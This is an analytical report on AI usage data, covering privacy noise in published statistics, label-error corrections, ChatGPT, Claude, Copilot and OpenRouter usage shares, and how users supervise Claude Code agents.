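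ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1) ÷ s).

If OpenAI sampled one message in a million, ε′ would be about 15.7. With 100,000 sampled messages, OpenAI's equations would then give noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4 messages per count.

If writing makes up a quarter of the 100,000 messages, ordinary sampling error is about 137 messages, so privacy noise of about 2.4 messages makes no practical difference. In a category with nine messages, sampling error is about three messages, so the same noise noticeably reduces precision. OpenAI warns that figures for small subsets, such as topics within a US state, are less precise. It also combines rare O*NET activities into an "other" category. In Signals, differential privacy therefore has little effect on broad topics, and most of the loss of detail comes from the small sample and the merged categories.

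The guarantee covers only single messages. Someone who sends ten messages about an illness gets a much weaker guarantee, because the ε for a group of records grows with the size of the group. For ten messages, ε would be about 20, and e^20 is nearly 500 million. Chatterji and colleagues describe the noise as hiding the "presence or absence of any single individual", which goes further than the formal guarantee. In practice the user is probably still safe, since a sample of one message in a million would rarely include any of the ten.

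### Differential privacy for conversation summaries

Adding noise to a count is simple, but Clio publishes written descriptions. Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania, which produces similar descriptions with a formal privacy guarantee. It adds noise when it places the cluster centres and again when it decides which clusters are large enough to keep. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations.

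Liu and colleagues tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's results:

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Share of topics recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No limit | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

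The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the "very low" setting to about 300 at "high". Tightening the setting from "very low" to "low" removed only 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics disappeared. Small topics seem likely to disappear first, because the same amount of noise affects a small cluster more.

Even the "high" setting isn't very private by the formal definition. The ε values of the separate steps add up, and with another 1 for the cluster sizes, the total is at least 4. In the worst case, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a conversation was in the data could become 98% sure that it was. A company that wanted a stronger guarantee from this version of Urania would have almost no topics left to publish.

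A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's remaining descriptions to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, although it gave both kinds an average score below 1.4 out of 5. So the privacy protections mainly narrowed the range of topics. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this loss to their clustering method, and a better one might preserve more topics.

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it has the same problem as Signals with people who appear more than once. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) proposes combining everything one user contributes and limiting its total influence before adding noise. The guarantee then covers the whole person, which is closer to what most users would expect, but the company has to limit how much its heaviest users count.

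### Checking the labels

These protections don't make the labels correct. To check their labels, Chatterji and colleagues had people label conversations from WildChat and compared those labels with the model's. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study's methods, reports that the sample was 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed. When people can't agree whether a message is about work, there may be no correct label to compare with the model's.

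The simplest way to score agreement is to count how often two annotators choose the same label. Anthropic used this measure for a study of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025, revising its definitions and prompts on WildChat until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time.

Whether 80% is good depends on how common the labels are. Suppose two annotators each mark 10% of messages as work, at random. They will both say "work" 1% of the time and both say "not work" 81% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of messages without reading any of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

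κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each annotator marks half the messages as work, chance agreement is 50%, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. If each marks only 10%, the same 80% gives a kappa of about −0.1. An 80% threshold is therefore a weak test for rare labels, and many of the most interesting labels are rare.

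Kappa measures how much two sets of labels differ, but not in which direction. A classifier that misses half of all work messages could have the same kappa as one that wrongly marks many personal messages as work, but the first would make the published share of work messages too low and the second would make it too high.

### How small errors inflate small categories

To predict the effect on a published share, researchers need two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the proportion of true members of a category that the classifier finds. *Specificity* is the proportion of non-members that it correctly leaves out. Together they give

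observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose users ask for legal advice in 2% of conversations, and a classifier identifies these conversations with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Out of 10,000 conversations, 200 are about legal advice, and the classifier finds 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,800, which is 196 conversations. The published share would be 376 out of 10,000, or 3.76%, nearly twice the true figure, and 52% of the flagged conversations would be false positives.

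The errors also make growth look smaller than it is. If the true share doubled from 2% to 4%, the observed share would rise by only 47%, from 3.76% to 5.52%.

High overall accuracy doesn't prevent this. In Clio's test with 20 equally common topics, 6% of conversations were assigned to the wrong topic. If those errors were spread evenly, each topic wrongly received about 0.3% of the conversations that belonged elsewhere. That hardly matters for a topic with 5% of the total, but for a topic with a true share of 0.5%, the same error rates would give an observed share of about 0.8%, and roughly 40% of the conversations assigned to it would be wrong.

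Researchers who know the error rates can reverse the calculation:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the legal category this gives (0.0376 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02, which is the correct 2%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the researchers assumed 99%, they would get 3.1%; if they assumed 97%, they would get 0.9%; and at 96% the corrected share would be below zero.

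A classifier's error rates have to be measured on the same population as the published figures. Many WildChat conversations that aren't about legal advice are requests for fiction or image prompts, which a classifier can easily rule out. A company's own logs may contain far more refund policies, contracts and compliance reports. These are much easier to confuse with legal advice, so a classifier with 99% specificity on WildChat could have 97% on the logs. Correcting the logs with the WildChat rate would give the wrong estimate, however carefully people had labelled the WildChat sample.

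A small sample adds to the problem, because a category with a 2% share would appear only about three times among 149 conversations, far too few to estimate sensitivity. If specificity were around 98%, the estimate from the other 146 would have a margin of error of more than two percentage points. The correction would be almost useless for a category that small, though it could still work for a broad one such as writing. People would have to read about 5,000 randomly sampled conversations from the company's own logs to find 100 true examples of a 2% category, and these systems are designed to avoid that kind of reading.

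Some published shares are far smaller than 2%. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and reported that 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 0.3% of other conversations, more than half of that 0.51% would be mistakes. In about 0.01%, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. If the whole sample was American, those shares equal about 25 and five conversations.

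The classifier flagged five of the 250,000 conversations as breaking the rules, so at most five were wrongly flagged. It may have missed others, but if it caught only half of all violations, the true share would still be only about 0.004%. Anthropic's conclusion that such requests are rare therefore holds unless the classifier missed nearly all of them. The exact figure is much less certain, because with only five flagged, the 95% range from chance alone is roughly two to twelve cases.

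## What people do with consumer chatbots

Most messages to ChatGPT are unrelated to paid work. People mostly ask it for advice, facts or help with a piece of text. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues and OpenAI's Signals tables, which continue it. Anthropic and Microsoft have published similar figures for Claude and Copilot. The three companies sort conversations differently, but some trends appear in all three products, such as a decline in programming's share of chat.

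### The 2025 study of ChatGPT

The study covers messages that logged-in adults on consumer plans sent between May 2024 and July 2025. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the paper, gives the sample as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives 1.5 million conversations, possibly because someone counted messages as conversations. The difference hardly matters, because with a million random messages, the sampling error for a share of 30% would rarely exceed a tenth of a percentage point.

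Chatterji and colleagues put nearly 80% of conversations under three topics. *Practical guidance* covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. *Seeking information* covers looking things up, as people do with a search engine. *Writing* includes drafting, editing, translating and summarising. Only 4.2% of messages involved programming, 1.9% relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games and role-play. The programming figure excludes requests made through OpenAI's API, which many programmers use.

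Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. According to OpenAI, work messages also grew, but more slowly. Chatterji and colleagues attribute most of the shift to existing users changing what they did, so new, less technical users can explain only part of it.

Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT at work, making up about 40% of work messages in June 2025. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, quotes this figure from the ChatGPT study. Work messages were then 27% of all messages, so writing for work made up about 11% of the total.

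### Asking, doing and expressing

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted back. In *asking* messages, the user wants information or advice. In *doing* messages, the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task, and in *expressing* messages, the user wants neither. A tenant with a leaking ceiling might ask whether the landlord has to fix it, tell ChatGPT to write the landlord a letter, or just complain about the flat. Over the whole sample, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing.

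The order changes at work, where Chatterji and colleagues classed about 56% of messages as doing.

OpenAI described a move from asking to doing in its August 2026 post, but the share of doing was falling in the 2025 study. Costa-Gomes and colleagues quote a split of 51.6% asking, 34.6% doing and 13.8% expressing by late June 2025.

The growth of personal use could by itself lower the share of "doing" messages, in which people want ChatGPT to produce something. Suppose doing makes up 56% of work messages and 25% of other messages, and neither figure changes. If work falls from 51.6% of messages to 32.2%, as it did in Signals between July 2024 and September 2026, doing falls from 41% of all messages to 35%. The overall share of doing could therefore fall even while people hand over more of their work to ChatGPT.

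### ChatGPT use in September 2026

The October edition of Signals uses a million messages from each month, compared with 300,000 in the previous version. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 of OpenAI's files and gives these shares for the first and last months:

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
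| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Multimedia, such as making images | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help, including programming and maths | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic in every month since March 2025. Information seeking has risen to about one message in five, roughly level with writing, although Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that the increase is smaller than in OpenAI's earlier data. The three leading topics make up roughly 70% of messages, compared with nearly 80% in the 2025 study. Image requests and the change of method probably each explain some of that gap.

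The figures for work are also inconsistent between the two sources. In the 2025 study, the non-work share of messages had reached 73% by June 2025. In Signals, it was 67.8% in September 2026, up from 48.4% earlier in that series. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, also warns that the new series does not match the old one. One possible reason is that Signals gives extra weight to long conversations, and conversations about work may run longer.

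The number of work messages may still have grown, even though their share fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. Total messages would have to grow by 60% to offset that fall. OpenAI had 700 million weekly users when it announced the 2025 study, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion, a rise of about 70% in roughly a year. Unless each person now sends far fewer messages, people send more work messages to ChatGPT than they did in 2024. It is less clear whether the number of technical help messages has grown, because total messages would have to nearly triple to offset the fall in their share.

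Some of the missing work has probably moved to products that Signals doesn't cover. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that technical work is moving from chat to Codex. Business accounts may have a similar effect. When an employer buys ChatGPT accounts for its staff, their work messages leave the sample but the messages on their personal accounts stay, so the work share falls even if nobody changes how they work.

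Rijo reports that in September, about three-quarters of messages from free consumer accounts were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% of messages from accounts on Go, a low-cost paid consumer plan.

Multimedia is the fastest-growing topic. Its share of messages reached 7.8% in the second quarter of 2026, after OpenAI released a new image model in April, and 8.8% by September. New features can evidently change what people do with a chatbot within months, so a single quarter is a weak basis for a forecast.

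OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 O*NET activities. In the US, making decisions was the most common activity, at 21.6% of work messages (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). Giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%.

A message has both a topic and an activity, so these figures are consistent with the finding that writing leads at work. If a manager asks ChatGPT to reword a warning to an employee, the topic is writing, but the activity might be supervising staff. A shop owner's request for the drawbacks of two suppliers would probably count under decisions, even though the owner makes the choice. The figures therefore don't mean that ChatGPT makes a fifth of anyone's decisions.

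### Age, gender and country

Young adults still send a large share of messages, but that share has fallen. *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, a 2025 study from the Fuqua School of Business, reports that adults under 26 sent nearly half of the messages. In Signals, which uses slightly different age groups, the share from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% in July 2024 to 30.6% in September 2026. The share from people aged 65 and over tripled, but only to 2.7%.

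In the year to mid-2026, the share of messages sent by people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. In Southeast Asia, it rose in six of eight countries, but only slightly. These figures exclude people who haven't told OpenAI their age.

The gender gap in ChatGPT use has closed, at least by OpenAI's measure, which relies on first names. Users with typically feminine names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), they are furthest ahead in countries including Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, while users with typically masculine names dominate in countries including Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali. More than half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

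Countries also differ in what people ask for. In Brazil and Colombia, more than one message in ten involves multimedia. Several countries outside the richest markets have moved up OpenAI's rankings of messages per person. The Dominican Republic and Haiti rose the most in the first quarter of 2026, gaining nine places each, and Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most in the second quarter.

OpenAI also reports that people do more with ChatGPT the longer they have it. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The first figure is more informative because the second is a running total, which can't go down. Someone who edits one photo in March and never does it again still counts in June as having tried photo editing. The data include only accounts opened from mid-October 2025 and stop at the end of May 2026,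 so the six-month figures must come from people who joined in the first six or seven weeks.

### Claude chats

People use Claude for work more than they use consumer ChatGPT for work. For its March report, Anthropic compared a sample of a million conversations from one week of February 2026 on Claude.ai, its chat product, with a sample from November 2025. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, which leaves about 46% for work in both months.

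Anthropic attributes the change to students in some countries being on holiday during the February sample and to a wave of new users who began to arrive around then. These users brought more questions about sports results, product comparisons and home repairs. People who had joined a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users.

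These figures can't show that people move towards work as they gain experience. Anthropic compared different people at one point in time, and its sample excludes those who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. The early users may also have been programmers from the start. Chatterji and colleagues compared groups of ChatGPT users over time and found existing users moving towards personal use instead.

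Claude use also became less concentrated. The ten most common O*NET tasks made up 24% of conversations in November and 19% in February, partly because programmers were moving their coding from chat to Claude Code, which shrank some of the largest categories. Computer and mathematical tasks were still the biggest group, at 35% of conversations. Anthropic calls the drop in concentration diversification, which is accurate in the sense that people's use was spread more evenly across tasks, but nearly every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier sample.

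In June, Anthropic looked at what people got from their conversations in chat and Cowork combined. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Work conversations most often produced a document or report (20%), and only 9% produced an explanation. Among personal conversations, 25% produced an explanation and 6% a document. In coursework, explanations and documents each made up about a fifth.

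Some types of output are a better guide than others to whether a conversation was for work or personal use. More than 80% of conversations that produced recipes, guidance or creative writing were personal, and about 80% of those that produced marketing content were for work. Plans and strategies split almost evenly, because the category includes both workout schedules and business plans. Translation also split evenly, so a study that recorded only the type of output would have to guess the purpose of conversations in either category.

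Personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and the change was largest in high-income countries. At weekends, people wrote fewer business letters and slide decks and asked more about medical problems and investments. Conversations about starting a business also peaked at weekends, while those about job applications became less common. Within the day, people asked for news at about 7 a.m. and for recipes at about 6 p.m., when recipe requests were 2.3 times as common as average. Requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m.

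### Copilot on phones and computers

Microsoft has the largest sample of the three. Costa-Gomes and colleagues analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January 7 to September 25, 2025, excluding business and school accounts. A classifier gave each conversation one of 30 topics, such as health and fitness, and one of 11 intents, such as getting advice. Microsoft's earlier, smaller study found that gathering information and writing were the work activities people most often wanted Copilot's help with.

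Over the whole period, technology was the most common topic, followed by work and career, and then health and fitness. The most common intents were searching for information and getting advice. On phones, health and fitness was the leading topic at every hour of the day, and the most common combination of topic and intent was searching for health information. On computers, work and career moved ahead of technology between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The sample had no business accounts, so some people evidently use personal accounts for their jobs.

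The timing resembles the pattern in Claude usage. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends. Religion and philosophy ranked higher late at night, and conversations about relationships rose around Valentine's Day. Between January and September, programming fell in the rankings while society, culture and history rose. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that existing users broadened their habits and that people with less technical backgrounds joined. Both explanations are plausible, but rankings based on all conversations combined can't show how much each contributed.

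Microsoft reports ranks but not shares. With 330 possible combinations of topic and intent, the top one could account for only a few per cent of conversations. Ranks also depend on how finely the researchers divide the topics. Microsoft separates programming from technology but puts exercise, diet and illness under one heading. If it had split that heading in three, health might not rank first on phones.

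Microsoft sampled about 144,000 conversations a day regardless of how many people were using Copilot, so a quiet day in January counts as much in the pooled results as a busy one in September. If use grew over the year, the overall ranking gives too much weight to the early months, when, by Microsoft's account, more of the users were developers.

### Emotional support and companionship

Posts in online forums are good evidence that a use of AI exists and matters to people, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because people choose what to post about. Someone whose chatbot helped them through a divorce might well write about it, while hardly anyone would start a thread about a reworded refund policy. The best-known source for the popular claim that therapy and companionship are now the leading uses of AI is a 2025 ranking that the writer Marc Zao-Sanders based on forum posts.

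Usage logs give much smaller figures. In the 2025 ChatGPT study, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages and games and role-play another 0.4%, for a total of 2.3%. In Anthropic's study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025, interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and role-play together made up 2.9% of conversations, with companionship and role-play accounting for less than 0.5%. Copilot has no comparable percentage, but neither relationships nor personal growth and wellness was among its five most common topics.

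Labelling errors can easily inflate shares this small, but the popular claim could be true only if the ChatGPT classifier had missed many emotional and companionable messages. Writing was 21.4% of messages in September 2026, after a long decline. For emotional and companionable messages to match even that share, the classifier would have to have missed nearly nine in ten of them, which seems very unlikely.

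A narrow definition of emotional conversations could miss more of them than classifier errors do. Someone who asks how to tell their brother they can't lend him money again may want comfort as much as advice, but their message could easily count as practical guidance. If they ask for a draft of the text, it would probably count as writing. The share of conversations with some emotional content is therefore likely to be well above 2%.

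Broader categories put a rough upper limit on the share of ChatGPT messages sent just for conversation. In the 2025 study, 11% of messages were "expressing", meaning that the user wanted neither information nor a task done. These include thanks, jokes and greetings, so only some of them can be companionship. In the Signals data, if information seeking was about 21% of messages in September 2026, the five topics with known shares leave about 16% for self-expression and unclassified messages combined. Even if all of these were companionship, the category would still be smaller than writing and far smaller than practical guidance.

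Health was the leading topic on phones in Copilot's results, and the most common combination was health with searching, which would include someone looking up the dose of a painkiller. Costa-Gomes and colleagues interpret health's lead as a sign that people treat Copilot as a "confidant". Health with advice, which also reached the top ten on phones, fits that interpretation better. But Microsoft's advice category covers feedback and brainstorming as well as emotional support, so the category's high rank doesn't show how often people wanted comfort.

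The evidence better supports the weaker claim that these uses are growing. The share of ChatGPT messages classed as Expressing had reached 13.8% by late June 2025, above its average for the whole study, and Rijo finds that people now use ChatGPT more for chatting than they did in 2024. Requests to Claude for emotional support rise at weekends, though Anthropic does not report their share of usage.

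A small share of messages can also come from a large share of people. If one in every 50 of each user's messages were about a personal trouble, such messages would make up 2% of the total, and everyone would be using the chatbot for support. The same 2% could come from a few people who talk to it for hours each night. These situations would call for very different responses, but readers can't tell from the published shares which is the case.

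The figures also cover only general-purpose chatbots, and the ChatGPT figures cover only adults. People use companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI largely to talk with a character, and those apps keep their own logs. Including them would raise the share of such use for AI as a whole. The size of the increase depends on how many messages their users send, which the ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot logs don't record.

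## What API traffic and agent sessions show

In the 2025 ChatGPT study, programming made up 4.2% of messages, while games and role-play made up 0.4%. On OpenRouter, these were the two largest uses in late 2025. Many of OpenRouter's customers are developers who build models into their own software, so its traffic includes use of coding tools and role-play apps that doesn't appear in ChatGPT and Claude chat logs.

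### How the OpenRouter study worked

OpenRouter lets developers use models from many companies through one account and one API. Normally, they would need a separate account and separate request code for each company. The developer names a model in each request, and OpenRouter forwards the request to a company that runs that model. By late 2025, OpenRouter's selection had grown to more than 300 models from over 60 companies.

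Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), got token counts and model choices from metadata. The metadata didn't include topics, so they used a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to let OpenRouter analyse their text in return for a discount. They ran up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt through an off-the-shelf Google classifier, which returned a category, such as "Roleplaying Games", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. They ignored labels scoring below 0.5 and merged the rest into broad groups.

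The thousand characters the classifier reads are roughly 250 tokens of English, or about 4% of an average prompt on OpenRouter. API prompts often begin with a developer's standing instructions. If the Sydney shop's ordering system put the whole refund policy at the top of each request, the classifier would label the policy instead of the customer's complaint. The discount for sharing prompts probably skews the sample too, because a hobbyist has more reason than a hospital to accept it.

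### Programming and role-play on OpenRouter

Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November. The starting figure is uncertain. They say consistent topic labels only became available in May 2025, so an earlier figure would depend on labels they didn't consider consistent. If the 11% comes from May, programming's share more than quadrupled in about six months.

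Free access may explain part of the rise. xAI gave its model away for a time, and programming often made up more than 80% of its tokens. Programming requests are three to four times as long as general ones, so programming would make up a much smaller share of requests than of tokens.

Role-play was the largest use of open-weight models, at about 52% of tokens, followed by programming at 15–20%. The classifier labeled nearly 60% of all role-play tokens as role-playing games and another 15.4% as adult content. Aubakirova and colleagues count adult content as role-play in the PDF of the study but list it as a separate category in the web version. If adult content makes up the same share of role-play with open-weight models as it does overall, removing it would lower the 52% to about 44%.

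Aubakirova and colleagues think open-weight models attract role-play because they often have looser content filters. That is probably part of the explanation, but closed models still handled about 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025, down from roughly 70% in May. These figures also allow a rough estimate for the whole platform. Open-weight models handled the other 58% of role-play tokens and about a third of all tokens, so role-play's share of all tokens was about

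0.33 × 0.52 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 30%.

The estimate assumes that all three figures describe the same weeks. It is probably too high, because most of the study's category figures leave out requests that fit no category. Even so, role-play clearly has a far larger share on OpenRouter than in ChatGPT or Claude chat, which supports the suspicion that general chatbots' logs understate role-play in AI use as a whole.

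Chinese models accounted for much of the growth in open-weight use. Their share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13% over the year. DeepSeek's open-weight models processed 14.4 trillion tokens, more than those of Qwen, Meta and Mistral combined.

### Longer prompts and reasoning models

The average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, and the average reply grew from about 150 tokens to 400. The growth is clearer than the exact averages, because Aubakirova and colleagues also report an average of just over 5,400 tokens for prompt and reply together, less than their figure for prompts alone. Programming accounted for most of the growth. Programming prompts often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed fairly short.

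Coding agents would produce this pattern. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software has to resend the job's history at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000 more. Over 20 steps it sends 290,000 tokens, an average of 14,500 per request, even if its user typed only one sentence.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, handled a negligible share of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 and more than half by late 2025. The figure includes every token these models handled, even for simple questions, so it doesn't mean that half of all text was reasoning. It also doesn't show that users wanted more reasoning, since companies were making it a standard feature of their new models during the same months.

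Aubakirova and colleagues conclude from these trends and a rise in tool use that the median request is now part of an "agent-like loop". Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the median request in late 2025 could still have been a simple question. An average can quadruple when a minority of requests become very long, and those requests also count for more in shares of tokens.

### How far OpenRouter resembles other use

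Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter's traffic a "representative cross-section" of how developers and end-users use models, but in their limitations section they describe it as a partial view from a single platform, without data on enterprise use, local models or companies' internal systems.

In late 2025, programming and technology each made up 29% of the tokens that OpenAI's models handled on OpenRouter. The mix of messages in ChatGPT is very different, even allowing for the longer prompts in programming. About 83% of OpenRouter's tokens were in English, whereas more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in another language.

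OpenRouter may not even represent API use well. A company that has settled on one provider can buy from it directly, so a broker like OpenRouter is most useful to people who want to compare models or switch between them. A few large customers can also change the results. Science made up more than half of the tokens sent to OpenAI's models on OpenRouter early in 2025 and under 15% by the end of the year. The end of one or two big projects is a more likely explanation than thousands of developers losing interest in science at once. The "science" label is also misleading, because about 80% of the platform's science tokens concerned machine learning and AI.

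The study is therefore most useful as evidence about developers who compare different models. It is also a year old, and its data ends before most of the growth in agents in 2026.

### Businesses that use Claude through the API

Anthropic can examine requests that customers send directly to its own API, most of which come from businesses and developers. It sorts transcripts into five patterns that describe how people divide work with Claude. Two are forms of *automation*. In *directive* use, a person hands over a task with little further input, and in *feedback loops*, they hand over a task and then respond to the results. The other three, *learning*, *task iteration* and *validation*, are forms of *augmentation*. In task iteration, the person and the model develop something together, and in validation, the person asks for comments on their own work.

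Automation and augmentation are sometimes hard to tell apart. Anthropic gives "edit this email…make it more casual" as an example of a "feedback loop", which counts as automation. But a classifier could easily label a slightly longer exchange about the same email "task iteration", which counts as augmentation.

In Anthropic's September 2025 report, Appel and colleagues found automation in 77% of API transcripts and augmentation in 12%, while chat conversations split almost evenly between the two. The most common API uses were fixing software problems and debugging web applications, at about 6% each. Around 5% of the traffic involved building or testing AI systems, 4.7% involved marketing and similar writing, and 1.9% involved business and recruitment data.

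For its January report, Anthropic compared a million API records with a million chat conversations from one week in November 2025:

| | API | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Related to work | 74% | 46% |
| Directive | 64% | 32% |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 52% | 36% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 15% | 8% |
| Teaching and library tasks | 4% | 16% |
| Arts, design and entertainment tasks | 6% | 11% |
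| Estimated time for a person to do the task alone | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours |

Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic puts computer and mathematical tasks at 46% of API traffic, so differences of a few points between its reports may mean little. API traffic and chat differ by much more than that in their shares of teaching and directive use.

Much of the office work looks like routine tasks that software can run unsupervised. Anthropic found customers using Claude to write sales emails to other businesses (0.47% of API records), draft replies to business email (0.28%), build and maintain invoice systems (0.24%) and sort email into categories (0.23%). These and similar tasks raised the office and administrative share by three percentage points between August and November.

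Anthropic's API data exaggerates the difference in automation. Anthropic can't link API requests to one another, so it can only analyse one prompt and one response at a time. If a lawyer spent an hour revising a contract with a chat tool their firm had built on Claude, Anthropic might see thirty separate instructions. Some would probably count as directive, although the lawyer was working with the model throughout. The same problem may make the estimated task times too short, because a single record can be one step of a longer job.

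Anthropic measures automation separately from *autonomy*, which is how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude. Translating a paragraph is highly automated but involves little autonomy, because the original text determines most of the translation. On average, chat users left more decisions to Claude than API customers did, even though API use was far more automated. Businesses seem to have handed over many narrow tasks completely, but fewer of the tasks that need judgment.

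Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code had grown into a large share of the sampled API traffic by February. Two other uses had at least doubled their share in three months: sales outreach (such as researching potential customers) and automated trading (such as monitoring markets and proposing investments).

Over the same period, automation fell sharply in the API data. In chat, augmentation barely changed, from 52% to 53% of conversations, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The site attributes the API fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. The arrival of Claude Code could also have lowered the figure, since programmers guide an agent more closely than the owner of an invoice system guides the processing of each invoice. In either case, the fall isn't evidence that businesses went back to doing automated tasks themselves.

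### Claude Code compared with chat

Claude Code is Anthropic's product, so Anthropic can follow a whole session. In the June report, Anthropic rated autonomy from 1 to 5 in Claude Code sessions and in chat and Cowork conversations, then compared the two groups by type of output. Claude Code had the higher average for 26 of 31 types. The difference was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets and 0.37 points over all conversations.

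Anthropic estimates that about a third of that gap comes from differences in what people make. On any product, Claude has many choices to make when it builds an app, website or game and few when it translates or calculates, so a product that people use mainly to build apps will have a higher average. The other two thirds, or about 0.25 points, comes from people leaving more to Claude for the same kind of task. Blog posts are the clearest case, since they typically take one prompt in Claude Code but a long exchange in chat or Cowork.

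Anthropic suggests that the product probably matters more than the model, because the gap remains when both products run on Sonnet. But people choose which product to use, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the product from that choice. Someone who already knows what they want from a blog post may use Claude Code, while someone still working out their argument may prefer chat. The label "blog post" is also broad enough to hide differences in the tasks.

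People use Claude Code outside work too, though it has less personal use than chat. At weekends, a smaller share of sessions is on backend architecture, API debugging and data storage, and a larger share is on games, trading and designing AI agents.

### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and that hardly changed in the months before the study. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat.

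If a programmer gave Claude Code 50 instructions a day and their turns followed the overall pattern, they would have a one-in-a-thousand turn of that length about once every 20 working days. The rise was steady, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool with more ambitious jobs. The later fall came as the number of users doubled and people returned from holidays, so the types of user and project evidently matter too.

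By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve its own actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. That is plausible, but users who switch off step-by-step approval can no longer stop the agent by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt it. Interruptions would rise with automatic approval even if people watched less closely. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

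Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. On complex tasks, it did so more often than users interrupted it, and it stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary, so their number doesn't show whether Claude asks at the right moments.

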